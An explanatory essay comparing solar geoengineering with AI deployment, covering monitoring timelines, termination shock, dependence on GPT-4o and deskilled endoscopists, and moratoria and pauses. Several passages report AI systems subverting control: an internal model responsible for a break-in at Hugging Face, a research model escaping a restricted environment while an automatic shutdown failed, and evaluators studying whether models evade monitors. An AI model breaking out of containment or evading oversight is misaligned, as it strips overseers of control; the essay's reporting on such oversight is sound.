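Outsiders can see a fleet of aircraft but not an AI model that only its developer's staff are using. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also points out that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model.

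The four organisations that OpenAI admitted in November 2026 have different jobs. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), Apollo's team of six will spend four months studying whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke them to try, whether they have tried during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal such attempts. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's monitors may have missed. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

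*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce will check how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and may request redactions of confidential information.

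The most important restriction is that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model mainly responsible for the July break-in was one of these. The board's safety committee will get the unredacted findings, so a warning could still reach people able to act on it, but the public would have to trust them to do so.

Access to employees is also limited. NPR reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with any employee the company has not approved in advance, and that they cannot read its internal Slack messages. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Researchers at Nightingale, another AI safety group, said these limits could prevent Apollo from reaching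 a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Even so, the terms are better than they were a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes contracts that required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing. Apollo says OpenAI can now ask it to remove confidential information, but cannot ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI still wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but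 less sense if the finding is that OpenAI should not release the model.

These pilots are more like an audit than continuous monitoring. Apollo's four months end in March 2027, and OpenAI may well have a new model by then. The pilots would have a lasting benefit if the assessors found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring and OpenAI fixed them, because OpenAI will use the same monitors on the next model.

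### Models that nobody is watching

A developer cannot monitor an open-weight model that someone else runs on their own computers. The developer has no logs to search and may not know how many copies exist. Cloud companies and other hosts can monitor the copies on their own machines, but a criminal can avoid using those hosts.

Developers can partly compensate by testing for the worst case before release. For example, OpenAI retrained its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, then checked whether it crossed the company's risk thresholds. Outside experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI changed the final procedure in response. The test estimates what a malicious user could do with the techniques known at the time. If somebody later discovers a better technique, the developer may learn of it only when victims report the harm.

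### Which harms would show in time

In a staged release, these results have to arrive before the next step. An SAI operator following a gradual plan would increase injections every year, and AI developers release new models every few months. In Petchetti and Visioni's simulations, the cooling increases for ten years, and the five strategies become distinguishable 8 to 14 years after it starts. The operator would therefore have reached most or all of the planned cooling before this evidence was available. The judgements below are inferences from the evidence above.

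| Harm or warning sign | How soon monitoring could reveal it | Before the next step? |
|---|---|---|
| A large undeclared SAI programme | Days to weeks | Yes |
| Droplets that grow too large or fall out too soon | Months to a few years | Often, if the instruments are ready |
| Regional effects of a poorly chosen injection strategy | About 8 to 14 years | No |
| Less rain in one region | Decades | No |
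| A sudden change in a chatbot's behaviour | Days | Yes |
| Misbehaviour by agents inside an AI company | Minutes, if the monitors work | Sometimes |
| Lost skills, worse mental health or fewer jobs because of AI | Years | No |
| Misuse of an open-weight model | After victims or investigators notice | Seldom |

When a harm would appear too late, monitors can look for an earlier sign. SAI operators could measure how much the droplets warm the lower stratosphere without waiting decades for a result. In simulations, this warming affects tropical rain. An employer could have staff do some tasks without AI every few months and measure how well they do. Either measurement would justify a pause only if people had agreed beforehand how large a change should trigger one, and they would have to set that threshold without knowing exactly how much harm it predicts.

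## Reversibility, termination shock and dependence

An early warning is useful only if stopping would help. People call an activity reversible when they mean that somebody can stop it, that its effects fade afterwards, or that stopping does no harm, but an activity can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, a patient can stop taking steroid tablets at any time, and the drug soon leaves the body. But stopping suddenly after months of use can be dangerous, because the body has come to make less of the hormone that the tablets imitate.

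Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) has a similar pattern. A government could ground its aircraft in a day, and most of the particles would fall out within two years, ending most of their direct effects, including the heating of the lower stratosphere. Some losses, such as species extinctions, would be permanent, and Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, say it is unclear whether nature would return to its earlier state after an extreme deployment. But the worst harm from a large programme might come from ending it.

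### How termination shock would work

Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, point out that a halt to solar geoengineering causes termination shock only if the cooling is large, ends suddenly and stays off for many months. The shock would develop in three steps:

1. **Greenhouse gases build up behind the cooling.** SAI removes none of them. At the present rate of about 0.25 °C per decade, a programme that cancelled all further warming would be hiding 1 °C after 40 years, while thermometers showed no change.
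2. **The flights stop and the particles fall out.** If particles last a year on average, about half are still aloft after eight months.
3. **The sunlight returns and the hidden warming follows.** Land warms quickly and the oceans slowly. In climate models, about a quarter of the eventual response to a sudden change in the energy balance arrives within a year, and half within ten.

Suppose a programme has run at a steady strength for fifty years and is keeping the planet 1 °C cooler than it would otherwise be. Because the oceans respond slowly, this is only about two-thirds of the 1.5 °C of cooling that the same injections would eventually produce. If the injections stop, half of that 1.5 °C, or 0.75 °C, returns as warming within ten years. The particles take a year or two to disappear, which reduces the figure to about 0.7 °C. The table gives a rough timetable, interpolated from Parker and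 Irvine's figures.

| Time since the last flight | Particles still aloft | Hidden warming that has returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% | Almost none |
| 1 year | 37% | About 0.2 °C |
| 2 years | 14% | About 0.3 °C |
| 5 years | Under 1% | 0.5 to 0.6 °C |
| 10 years | Practically none | About 0.7 °C |

If greenhouse gases are still adding 0.25 °C per decade, the planet warms by about 0.95 °C in the ten years after geoengineering stops, nearly four times the present rate. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* similarly describes temperatures rebounding over about a decade at several times the rate climate change alone would cause.

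After a sudden stop, the planet would warm to roughly the temperature it would have had without SAI, but people and wildlife would have one decade to adapt instead of several. Rainfall would also be disturbed for a time. Sudden dimming weakens monsoons, so sudden brightening should at first strengthen them.

### How fast species would have to move

Ecologists measure the danger to wildlife partly by climate velocity, the speed at which a species would have to travel to stay in the temperatures it is used to. The formula is simple:

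velocity = warming per year ÷ change in temperature per kilometre

In a made-up example, the land gets 1 °C cooler for every 150 km towards the pole. At today's warming rate of 0.025 °C a year, a species has to move 3.75 km a year to stay at the same temperature. At 0.095 °C a year, the average for the decade after termination in the example above, it has to move about 14 km a year, which a bird might manage but an oak wood could not.

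Trisos and colleagues made this calculation for the whole world in *Potentially dangerous consequences for biodiversity of solar geoengineering implementation and termination* (2018). According to SRM360, they found that species would have to move almost three times as fast on average after an abrupt end to SAI as under moderate climate change. The typical speed exceeded 10 km a year on land and in the sea. In some grasslands and forests, temperature and rainfall also shifted in sharply different directions, so a species that followed the temperature it needed would have moved away from the rainfall it needed.

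Climate velocity measures the pressure on a species but doesn't predict whether it will survive. Some species can reach cooler ground by moving a short way uphill, and others can tolerate several warm decades. Trisos and colleagues also studied a programme that starts and stops abruptly, which is close to the worst way to run one. Their result is good evidence that a termination shock would be severe for wildlife, but it doesn't measure how likely one is.

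### How much cooling could safely end overnight

A small programme could stop without causing a shock. Parker and Irvine adopt an earlier suggestion that termination should add no more than 0.2 °C of warming per decade. Since about half of the warming would occur within ten years of stopping, they conclude that the programme could provide at most roughly 0.4 °C of cooling. For a programme that had run for decades, the calculation above gives a slightly lower limit of about 0.3 °C.

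That is enough for some useful experiments. The ten-year test that MacMynowski and colleagues considered would cool the planet by about a quarter of a degree, so its operators could end it at any time. The gradual programme that Keith and MacMartin proposed would take about 25 to 30 years to reach the limit, assuming it offset half of the present warming. Parker and Irvine conclude that scientists could study the effects of real global cooling while still being able to stop it.

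But Reflective thinks that making real progress in understanding how SAI affects monsoons, El Niño and crops would take at least 0.5 °C of cooling for 20 years. By the same rough arithmetic, suddenly ending such a programme would add about 0.4 °C of warming in the following decade, twice the suggested maximum. If both sets of estimates are right, people could learn how SAI affects the monsoon only from a programme already too large to stop suddenly.

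They could still phase it out. At 0.2 °C per decade, removing 0.5 °C of cooling takes 25 years, and removing 1 °C takes 50. This adds to any warming that greenhouse gases are still causing, so a phase-out is much easier once emissions have fallen close to zero. If they stop because SAI has damaged a region's rainfall, the people there would have to live with some of the damage for most of the phase-out, or persuade everyone else to accept faster warming.

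### The case that the shock is avoidable

Parker and Irvine argue that commentators who rank termination shock among the greatest dangers of solar geoengineering have considered its severity but ignored its likelihood. Most simulations stop a very large programme instantly and never restart it, because that produces the clearest signal. A real operator would have several ways to prevent this outcome.

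One is simply to restart. The table above shows that almost nothing happens for the first month and not much for the first year. SRM360 cites a simulation in which a one-year interruption to a large programme lost 20% of the cooling, which then recovered quickly after the restart. (Brightening clouds over the sea would allow less time, because salt particles last only days, although the planet would still take weeks to warm substantially.)

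Somebody would also need working aircraft to prevent a termination shock. Parker and Irvine expect hundreds of aircraft spread across many airfields, so terrorists or an earthquake would be unlikely to destroy them all at once, though they concede that a cyberattack might disable a whole system. They recommend keeping spare equipment, and think several countries would maintain their own, as the European Union, China and Russia built satellite navigation systems even though they could use the American one.

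Money is unlikely to be the obstacle to sustaining solar geoengineering. Parker and Irvine assume a cost of $50 billion in the first year, on the high side of estimates at the time. World output would have to fall by more than 90% before that cost exceeded 1% of the remaining output of the twenty largest economies. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21%. The argument still holds under current estimates of a few tens of billions of dollars a year per degree of cooling.

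A hostile government would also find it hard to end the programme deliberately. If several countries can fly the missions, a government that wants to end them has to stop every other country from flying them too. Parker and Irvine also doubt that many opponents would want the programme to end suddenly. Similarly, people who campaign against a nuclear power station want it closed safely rather than left to melt down.

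These arguments are persuasive about ordinary disruptions, but a backup would have to be very large. To replace a whole 1 °C programme by itself, a country would need to keep enough aircraft for 1,800 take-offs a day, with crews, fuel and sulfur, on standby for decades. Parker and Irvine cite Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima accident as reminders that governments don't always pay for obvious precautions. Several partial backups in different countries might be more realistic, because restoring half of the cooling within a year would prevent much of the shock.

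If nobody can end a programme alone, its victims cannot end it either. Parker and Irvine acknowledge that a poor region, or conceivably most of the world, might suffer serious harm from SAI and be unable to stop it against the wishes of the powerful states. They think any harm worse than termination shock would probably appear while operators were slowly increasing the cooling. This is plausible for a harm that affects the whole planet, but less so for a drought in one country, which scientists might take decades to attribute to SAI. Such a drought could also be ruinous for the people there without being worse than a shock that hits everyone.

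### When another catastrophe ends the flights

Tang and Kemp reply that the danger comes from events that would disable every country's programme at about the same time. They call this a latent risk, one that lies dormant until something else goes badly wrong. In their view, SAI makes the likely outcomes of climate change milder and the unlikely ones much worse.

Their examples include a solar storm as strong as the Carrington Event of 1859, the usual benchmark for extreme space weather. Such a storm could damage power grids, satellites and aircraft electronics for months or years, and radiation would make high-altitude flights dangerous for crews. After a nuclear war, soot would block sunlight while the sulfate was still aloft, so survivors might face severe cold and then rapid warming as both cleared. A severe enough pandemic could leave too few people, or too little cooperation between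 governments, to keep the aircraft flying.

Tang and Kemp quote one estimate that an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia has a 0.9% chance of happening each year. If that chance stayed constant, the probability of at least one such war during a 50-year phase-out would be

1 − (1 − 0.009)⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

The cited estimates of the probability of a large solar storm run from 0.46% to 20.3% over roughly a decade. Over fifty years, the range would be about 2% to 68%, which is too wide to plan with. The nuclear figure comes from a single model and needs similar caution. But neither risk is negligible over the decades for which people might use SAI. A slow phase-out is the safest way to stop in normal times, but it extends the period in which a disaster could cause a sudden stop.

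Not every such disaster would cause a termination shock. A country far from the fighting might keep its aircraft, and a solar storm might do less damage than people fear. Tang and Kemp are less confident than Parker and Irvine that the survivors would use what they had left. They point to the COVID-19 pandemic. By one estimate, an extra three billion doses of vaccine would have cost $18–120 billion and brought $17.4 trillion in benefits, yet governments did not pay for enough production. This is a strong reply to the argument from cost, because governments may fail to take measures they can afford.

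The delay before the planet warms may also be less helpful after a catastrophe. It gives governments time to act, but it would also make SAI easy to neglect. People notice at once when hospitals have no electricity, but they would not feel the end of SAI for a year or so, and by then its crews might have dispersed.

Parker and Irvine accept that a "double catastrophe" is possible, but reply that the failure of farms and hospitals would also make a global disaster worse, and nobody concludes that we should do without farms or hospitals. That is fair, although people can decide beforehand how much to rely on SAI, which they can no longer do with farming.

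Both sides agree that small programmes carry little of this risk, and much of their disagreement is about how much warming people would choose to mask. Parker and Irvine point out that solar geoengineering need not be large to be useful. Tang and Kemp expect governments to turn to it as an emergency measure in a very hot world. By the arithmetic above, a disaster that ended a programme masking 0.3 °C would add about 0.2 °C of warming in ten years, while ending one masking 2 °C would add about 1.4 °C, when people were least able to cope.

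### Switching off an AI model

Whether an AI developer can reverse a deployment depends on what it has already released. A developer can usually replace a faulty version easily if it has kept the old one. OpenAI had done so with GPT-4o, and it rolled back an update that made the model flatter users within days of releasing it.

Withdrawing access is faster still. OpenAI has built a system that tracks the AI models running across its research computers, including agents in training and evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. It also halts output if the system itself fails, which is the safer default. The 35 seconds don't include the time before someone decides to stop. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown failed in September 2026,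 and a run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert until someone stopped it by hand.

Halting an AI model doesn't reverse what it has done. If an agent has deleted a hospital's records or copied a company's passwords, switching it off prevents further damage, but the hospital still has to restore its records from backups and the company still has to change its passwords. SAI operators could not remove the particles already in the air either, but these would fall out on their own.

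The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it. The developer can delete the official download page, and a government can order large hosting companies to remove their copies, but neither can erase the copies on private computers. A dangerous open-weight model may matter less after a few years, because defenders have fixed the flaws it could exploit or criminals have found something better. But its abilities remain the same, and people often discover ways to get more out of a model after its release.

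Knowledge is at least as hard to take back. The two researchers who replicated GPT-2 in 2019 did not need OpenAI's model weights, because the company had already published enough to show that such a model was possible and roughly how to build it.

The remaining obstacles to withdrawing an AI model come from its users. They may object strongly, as they did when OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o. They may also have lost the ability to manage without it, and a study of doctors in Poland offers some evidence of this.

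### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days from May 2024, longer than any other model except possibly the original one. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told Sam Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

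Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. About 13% described practical dependence, such as a creative business built around GPT-4o's habits, and 27% described an emotional attachment. About 6% described both. Many people had spent a long time learning how to get good results from GPT-4o, but their methods did not transfer to GPT-5. Others missed its manner. Lai also found that posts describing a loss of choice tended to mention users' rights more, so the abruptness of the change probably added to the anger.

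These posts came from only 381 accounts, all of which had chosen to use a campaign's hashtag. The posts give a good idea of why some people wanted GPT-4o back, but they cannot show how many of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users felt the same way. Wu's much larger collection of 61,846 posts, from August 2025 to March 2026, has the same limitation.

OpenAI managed the final retirement more carefully, announcing on 29 January 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). The company said it had used the feedback to make newer models warmer and easier to customise, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. But 0.1% of 500 million people would still be half a million. The figure may also understate how many people would have liked to keep the model, because it was no longer the default.

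Programmers could still use some older, fixed versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. But on 17 February the company removed the version that matched ChatGPT's more recent behaviour, and it had not released a permanent copy by the time of Wu's study. Anyone who relied on that version could not go back to it, although OpenAI presumably could.

So a company with complete technical control over its model gave way to its users within days, then took six months to withdraw the model for good. The delay probably did only modest harm this time, but it would have done more if GPT-4o had had a dangerous fault. There was already some reason for concern, since OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of how the GPT models respond to distressed users, reports one researcher's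 warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes the attachment itself a safety problem. This can happen without any intention on the model's part, because if developers train models to please people, the models that please them most will be the hardest to retire.

But some of the users had good practical reasons for preferring GPT-4o, and a developer that dismissed every complaint as unhealthy attachment would miss real faults in the replacement.

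### Endoscopists who worked with AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen. A review of 44 trials with more than 36,000 patients found that doctors using such software detected at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% without it.

Budzyń and colleagues studied how well doctors who have worked with AI perform colonoscopies without it. Zhou (2025) summarises the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 but continued to do some colonoscopies without it, depending on the date. The share of unaided examinations in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the introduction (795 examinations) to 22.4% in the three months after (648 examinations), a drop of 6.0 percentage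 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average. If AI caused the decline, three months were enough to weaken a skill that had taken them years to acquire.

The study by Budzyń and colleagues cannot establish that AI caused the fall in detection, because doctors were not randomly assigned to work with AI and the two groups of patients differed. Some of these differences make the result more convincing. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so detection should have risen slightly. The odds of finding an adenoma were 27% lower after the introduction of AI, and 31% lower after adjustment for such factors. Other causes remain possible, because the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find,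 and it included too few examinations to analyse each doctor separately. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may have missed mainly less dangerous growths.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, searched for direct evidence that doctors lose skills after using AI and found only this study. It calls the result an early signal, which seems right. The same 21% relative decline may not occur in other hospitals, let alone in other kinds of work.

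If the finding holds, introducing the software and then withdrawing it would leave patients worse off than never introducing it. In the 44 trials, AI raised adenoma detection by a factor of about 1.21. As a rough illustration, doctors who detect adenomas in 28.4% of patients unaided would detect them in 34.4% with AI. If the software were then withdrawn, their rate would fall to 22.4%, a loss of 12 percentage points after gaining 6. The illustration may exaggerate the gain, because Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier trials may have compared AI with doctors whose unaided detection had already declined.

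The study measured unaided work while the doctors were still using AI on other days, so it does not show whether their skill would return if they lost access to it. Experienced doctors might regain it within weeks. A doctor who trained with AI from the start would have no earlier skill to recover, and a hospital that had stopped teaching unaided examination would need to find people who could still teach it.

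### How far withdrawing AI resembles termination shock

People can come to depend on both SAI and AI, arranging their lives around a service and suffering if it ends. In both cases, the dependence grows with use, gives powerful groups a reason to continue, and makes a slow exit safer than a sudden one. This comparison is an inference from Parker and Irvine and the studies of GPT-4o and the endoscopists, none of which compares the two technologies.

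Losing access to AI and stopping SAI usually cause harm for different reasons. People who depend on AI struggle without it because their own abilities have declined while the tool did the work. Termination shock would come from greenhouse gases that had built up while SAI masked their warming effect, much as an infection can spread while painkillers hide the pain. The gases would build up even if everyone remembered how to live without SAI.

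The damage from deskilling is limited because an endoscopist cannot lose more skill than he has, but the warming hidden by SAI can keep growing as long as emissions continue. Stopping SAI, however, would return the planet to roughly the temperature it would have had without it, whereas people who lose an AI tool may perform worse than if they had never used it.

If SAI flights stop, the operator has months to restart them before the planet warms appreciably, but a hospital whose AI system goes down is affected immediately. An AI outage is more like a power cut, in that the disruption is immediate but engineers may be able to restore service within hours, and some users can switch to another supplier. GPT-4o's users disliked GPT-5, but most of them could still get their work done. Switching would not help if a government ordered every frontier model offline at once, or if rival products turned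 out to depend on the same data centres.

AI could also hide a growing burden in a few cases. In a made-up example, 1,000 cyberattacks a year succeed against a country's hospitals. The hospitals install an AI system that blocks 95% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Over the next decade, criminals improve so much that 20,000 attacks a year would succeed without the system. With it, 1,000 do, so officials see the same number as before it was installed. If the system fails, successful attacks rise twentyfold. This is close to termination shock because the threat grew independently of the defence, and the defence hid that growth.

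But defenders can reduce that burden in a way an SAI operator cannot. If they use AI to find and repair a flaw in a program, the repair remains after they switch the AI off. Repairing flaws is like removing carbon dioxide from the air, while blocking each attack is like reflecting sunlight. A hospital that relied mainly on repairs would be much less vulnerable to an interruption. AI-written software that nobody on the staff understands could create a similar burden, since it can accumulate for years before a company needs to maintain it by hand.

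Parker and Irvine's precautions therefore carry over to AI, but they work better for replacing a model than for preserving skills. A second supplier serves as the backup, and advance notice as the phase-out. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users about two weeks' notice, which is enough to move a set of instructions to another model but not to retrain a profession. The Polish doctors kept performing some colonoscopies without AI, and their unaided detection still fell, so occasional practice may not be enough to maintain a skill. Hospitals could at least test doctors regularly without the software to find out which ones need retraining.

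## Moratoria and pauses

A moratorium is an agreed or imposed halt to an activity, for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold. Much of its appeal is that if people find a technology hard to give up once they depend on it, halting it is easiest before they start using it.

Moratoria and pauses differ in what they forbid, when they end and who controls them. A ban on use lets researchers keep studying the technology, while a ban on research stops some or all of that study too. A conditional halt ends when somebody judges that its conditions have been met, so it may last a year or forever. A developer can pause and restart its own work without anyone's agreement. People often misunderstand each other because they use one word for all of these.

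### The 2010 decision on biodiversity

The nearest thing to an international halt on solar geoengineering comes from the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty with 196 parties. At a meeting in Japan in October 2010, the parties invited governments to ensure that "no climate-related geo-engineering activities that may affect biodiversity take place". The invitation covers technologies that deliberately reduce sunlight on a large scale. It applies until the world has effective, transparent and science-based control of geoengineering and an adequate scientific basis for going ahead, and governments have properly considered the environmental, social, economic and cultural risks.

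The parties made an exception for small scientific studies in a controlled setting. Researchers may run such a study only if they need it to collect specific data, have thoroughly assessed its possible environmental effects, and will not damage the environment of other countries.

Jinnah and Dove object to the common description of this decision as a ban or a moratorium. The parties *invited* governments to comply, and would have written "shall" if they had meant to bind them. The United States, where much of the research takes place, never joined the Convention. "Moratorium" still seems a fair word for the form of the decision, since the parties asked for a halt until conditions are met. But no government is legally obliged to observe it, and the parties appointed nobody to judge when they are met.

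The decision clearly covers a ten-year test that cools the whole planet. It probably doesn't cover a ten-tonne plume of sulfur dioxide, which could hardly affect biodiversity. Reflective's proposed release of 25,000 tonnes is harder to classify. Its effect on the climate would be too small to detect, but the cloud would spread across a hemisphere, which most people wouldn't call a controlled setting.

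### The campaign for non-use

In January 2022 a group of mostly European scholars published an open letter calling for an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering. They wanted governments to commit to five things: no public funding for developing the technology, no outdoor experiments, no patents, no deployment, and no acceptance of it as a policy option by international institutions, including in assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The proposal goes well beyond the 2010 decision because it would stop even small outdoor studies.

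More than 500 people have signed the letter, according to Jinnah and Dove. African environment ministers called for a non-use agreement in August 2023, and the European Parliament mentioned one in a resolution that November. In September 2026, the campaign was still inviting academics to sign on its website, Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement.

The campaigners' main argument is political. They say planetary use "cannot be fairly and effectively governed in the current system of international institutions", and that the risk would be unacceptable. If they are right about institutions, no measurement of droplets could change the conclusion, so it makes sense for them to oppose funding the measurements. A critic has to show either that fair control is possible or that going without the technology would be more dangerous than using it.

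Other scientists replied with open letters in favour of research. Academic critics objected most strongly to the demand against international assessment, because it would leave governments knowing less about the technology they were trying to control. This looks like the weakest of the five demands. A country enforcing non-use would need to recognise a secret programme and estimate its effects, and it would rely on the same climate simulations that researchers use to study SAI.

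Governments have not agreed even on gathering information. In 2019 Switzerland and ten supporting countries asked the United Nations Environment Assembly, the UN's main environmental forum, for an assessment of geoengineering technologies and how to govern them. They withdrew the proposal before a vote. Switzerland, Senegal and others brought a nearly identical one in 2024. The African Group warned of "severe and maybe even existential risks" from solar geoengineering, but also proposed a scientific consultative group with balanced regional membership. Negotiators cut the text to a request for a report on options for a public store of existing information. They could not agree on that either, and the sponsors withdrew the proposal.

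Jinnah and Dove report that there were arguments in 2024 about which institutions to involve, whether to study benefits as well as risks, and whether to include social science. Each side had reason to fear how the study would be framed, because assessing risks alone would help opponents, and including benefits might make the technology look like a normal policy option.

### National and state bans

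In January 2023 Mexico issued a public statement prohibiting large-scale solar geoengineering, after the balloon company Make Sunsets released sulfur dioxide there without permission. One of its complaints was that nobody had consulted it. At the Environment Assembly a year later, Mexico deplored experiments carried out without the consent of states, Indigenous peoples or local communities. Jinnah and Dove take this wording to mean that Mexico's opposition depends on whether consent is given.

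At least three American states had passed bans by late 2026: Tennessee in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana in 2025. Tennessee prohibits releasing chemicals or apparatus into the air "with the express purpose of affecting temperature, weather, or the intensity of the sunlight". Breaking Florida's law is a felony, with a fine of up to $100,000. Legislators in many other states have introduced similar bills, and Jinnah and Dove trace the movement largely to the false belief that aircraft are secretly spraying harmful chemicals.

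Tennessee's law depends on intent and sets no minimum quantity. An airliner may emit sulfur over the state, but a scientist who released a few grams to study how particles reflect sunlight might break the law. The ban would also do little to keep out particles released elsewhere, because stratospheric winds would carry them over the state. State bans are therefore much better at stopping local research than at preventing solar geoengineering.

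### A halt on use that permits research

The historian Gilman, in *Hazy Ideas*, proposes nearly the reverse, with an international moratorium on large-scale use and publicly governed research. He would allow small outdoor experiments after an impact assessment and public consultation, under independent oversight.

Gilman also specifies when governments should reconsider. He sets ten conditions, and all ten must hold before they may even reassess the question:

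- Three concern the climate. Warming must have exceeded 2.0 to 2.5 °C for five to ten years in a row despite the greatest feasible cuts in emissions. Scientists must be sure that a major tipping point, such as the irreversible collapse of an ice sheet, is close and otherwise unavoidable. And extreme weather must have left more than a quarter of humanity short of food or water.
- Four concern knowledge and equipment, including more than 90% confidence about global and regional effects, and a proven way to stop safely.
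- Three concern politics, including a ratified international framework that provides for compensation.

These conditions are far more specific than those of 2010, which makes them easier to criticise. If each had an 80% chance of holding in some future emergency, and the chances were independent, the chance of all ten holding would be about 11%. In practice, some of the conditions make others harder to meet. A new treaty, for example, would be hard to ratify while two billion people were short of food. One of Gilman's readers objected that if a bloc of oil-producing states refused to cut emissions, the world would never meet the requirement for maximum effort, even as the ice sheets collapsed.

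The conditions would also delay deployment. Human activity has warmed the planet by about 1.4 °C. At 0.25 °C per decade, warming would reach 2.0 °C around 2050, and the required years above that level would last until at least 2055. Returning to 1.5 °C would then take half a degree of cooling, which is more than a programme could safely stop all at once. A government that began earlier and cooled the planet less would not face that risk for decades.

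Gilman's proposal is still the most useful of these models because it separates the activity that exposes everyone from the studies that expose almost nobody. Its weaknesses are the number of conditions it sets and what some of them require.

### Calls to pause AI

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted developers to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. They also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who founded a rival AI company the same year, but no leading developer stopped.

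The institute's statement of October 2025 was much shorter and went further. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. Like the 2010 decision on biodiversity, the statement sets conditions for ending the halt but does not specify who would judge whether they have been met.

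The two documents also differ in what they forbid. A regulator could enforce something like the 2023 limit by counting the computation in a training run. A ban on superintelligence targets what the finished model can do, which developers cannot reliably predict from the size of the run. To enforce it, a regulator would have to stop some runs that would have turned out harmless.

In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask for a pause. They wanted the effort to be international because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

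On 12 September Amodei went further and called on AI companies to slow down. He warned that swarms of agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Sam Altman and Musk agreed with him, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, while President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns.

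Competition law is an obstacle to pausing AI that solar geoengineering does not face. Companies that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted the US government to waive antitrust law so that companies could coordinate. Nine days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a lawsuit alleging that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. Even if the suit fails, it gives a cautious company's lawyers a reason to advise against such agreements.

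### OpenAI's pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI has stopped some of its own work twice. Its pause in August was the first time it had halted any AI development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

| | August 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Background | The break-in at Hugging Face, and early evidence that the Astra model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking | A research model got out of a restricted environment |
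| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Training, evaluation and use with tools of the most capable models |
| For how long | Two weeks | About eleven days |
| What changed before restart | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Training lost all internet access, and OpenAI fixed flaws that its own agents had found |
| What stayed stopped | The largest planned training run, and many uses of Astra | The model that got out, which OpenAI planned to replace with a fresh run |

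Fortune reports that OpenAI had committed in advance to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" level. That commitment affected what the company did, which the 2023 letter did not. But OpenAI itself wrote the rule, decided that it applied and decided when the pause was over.

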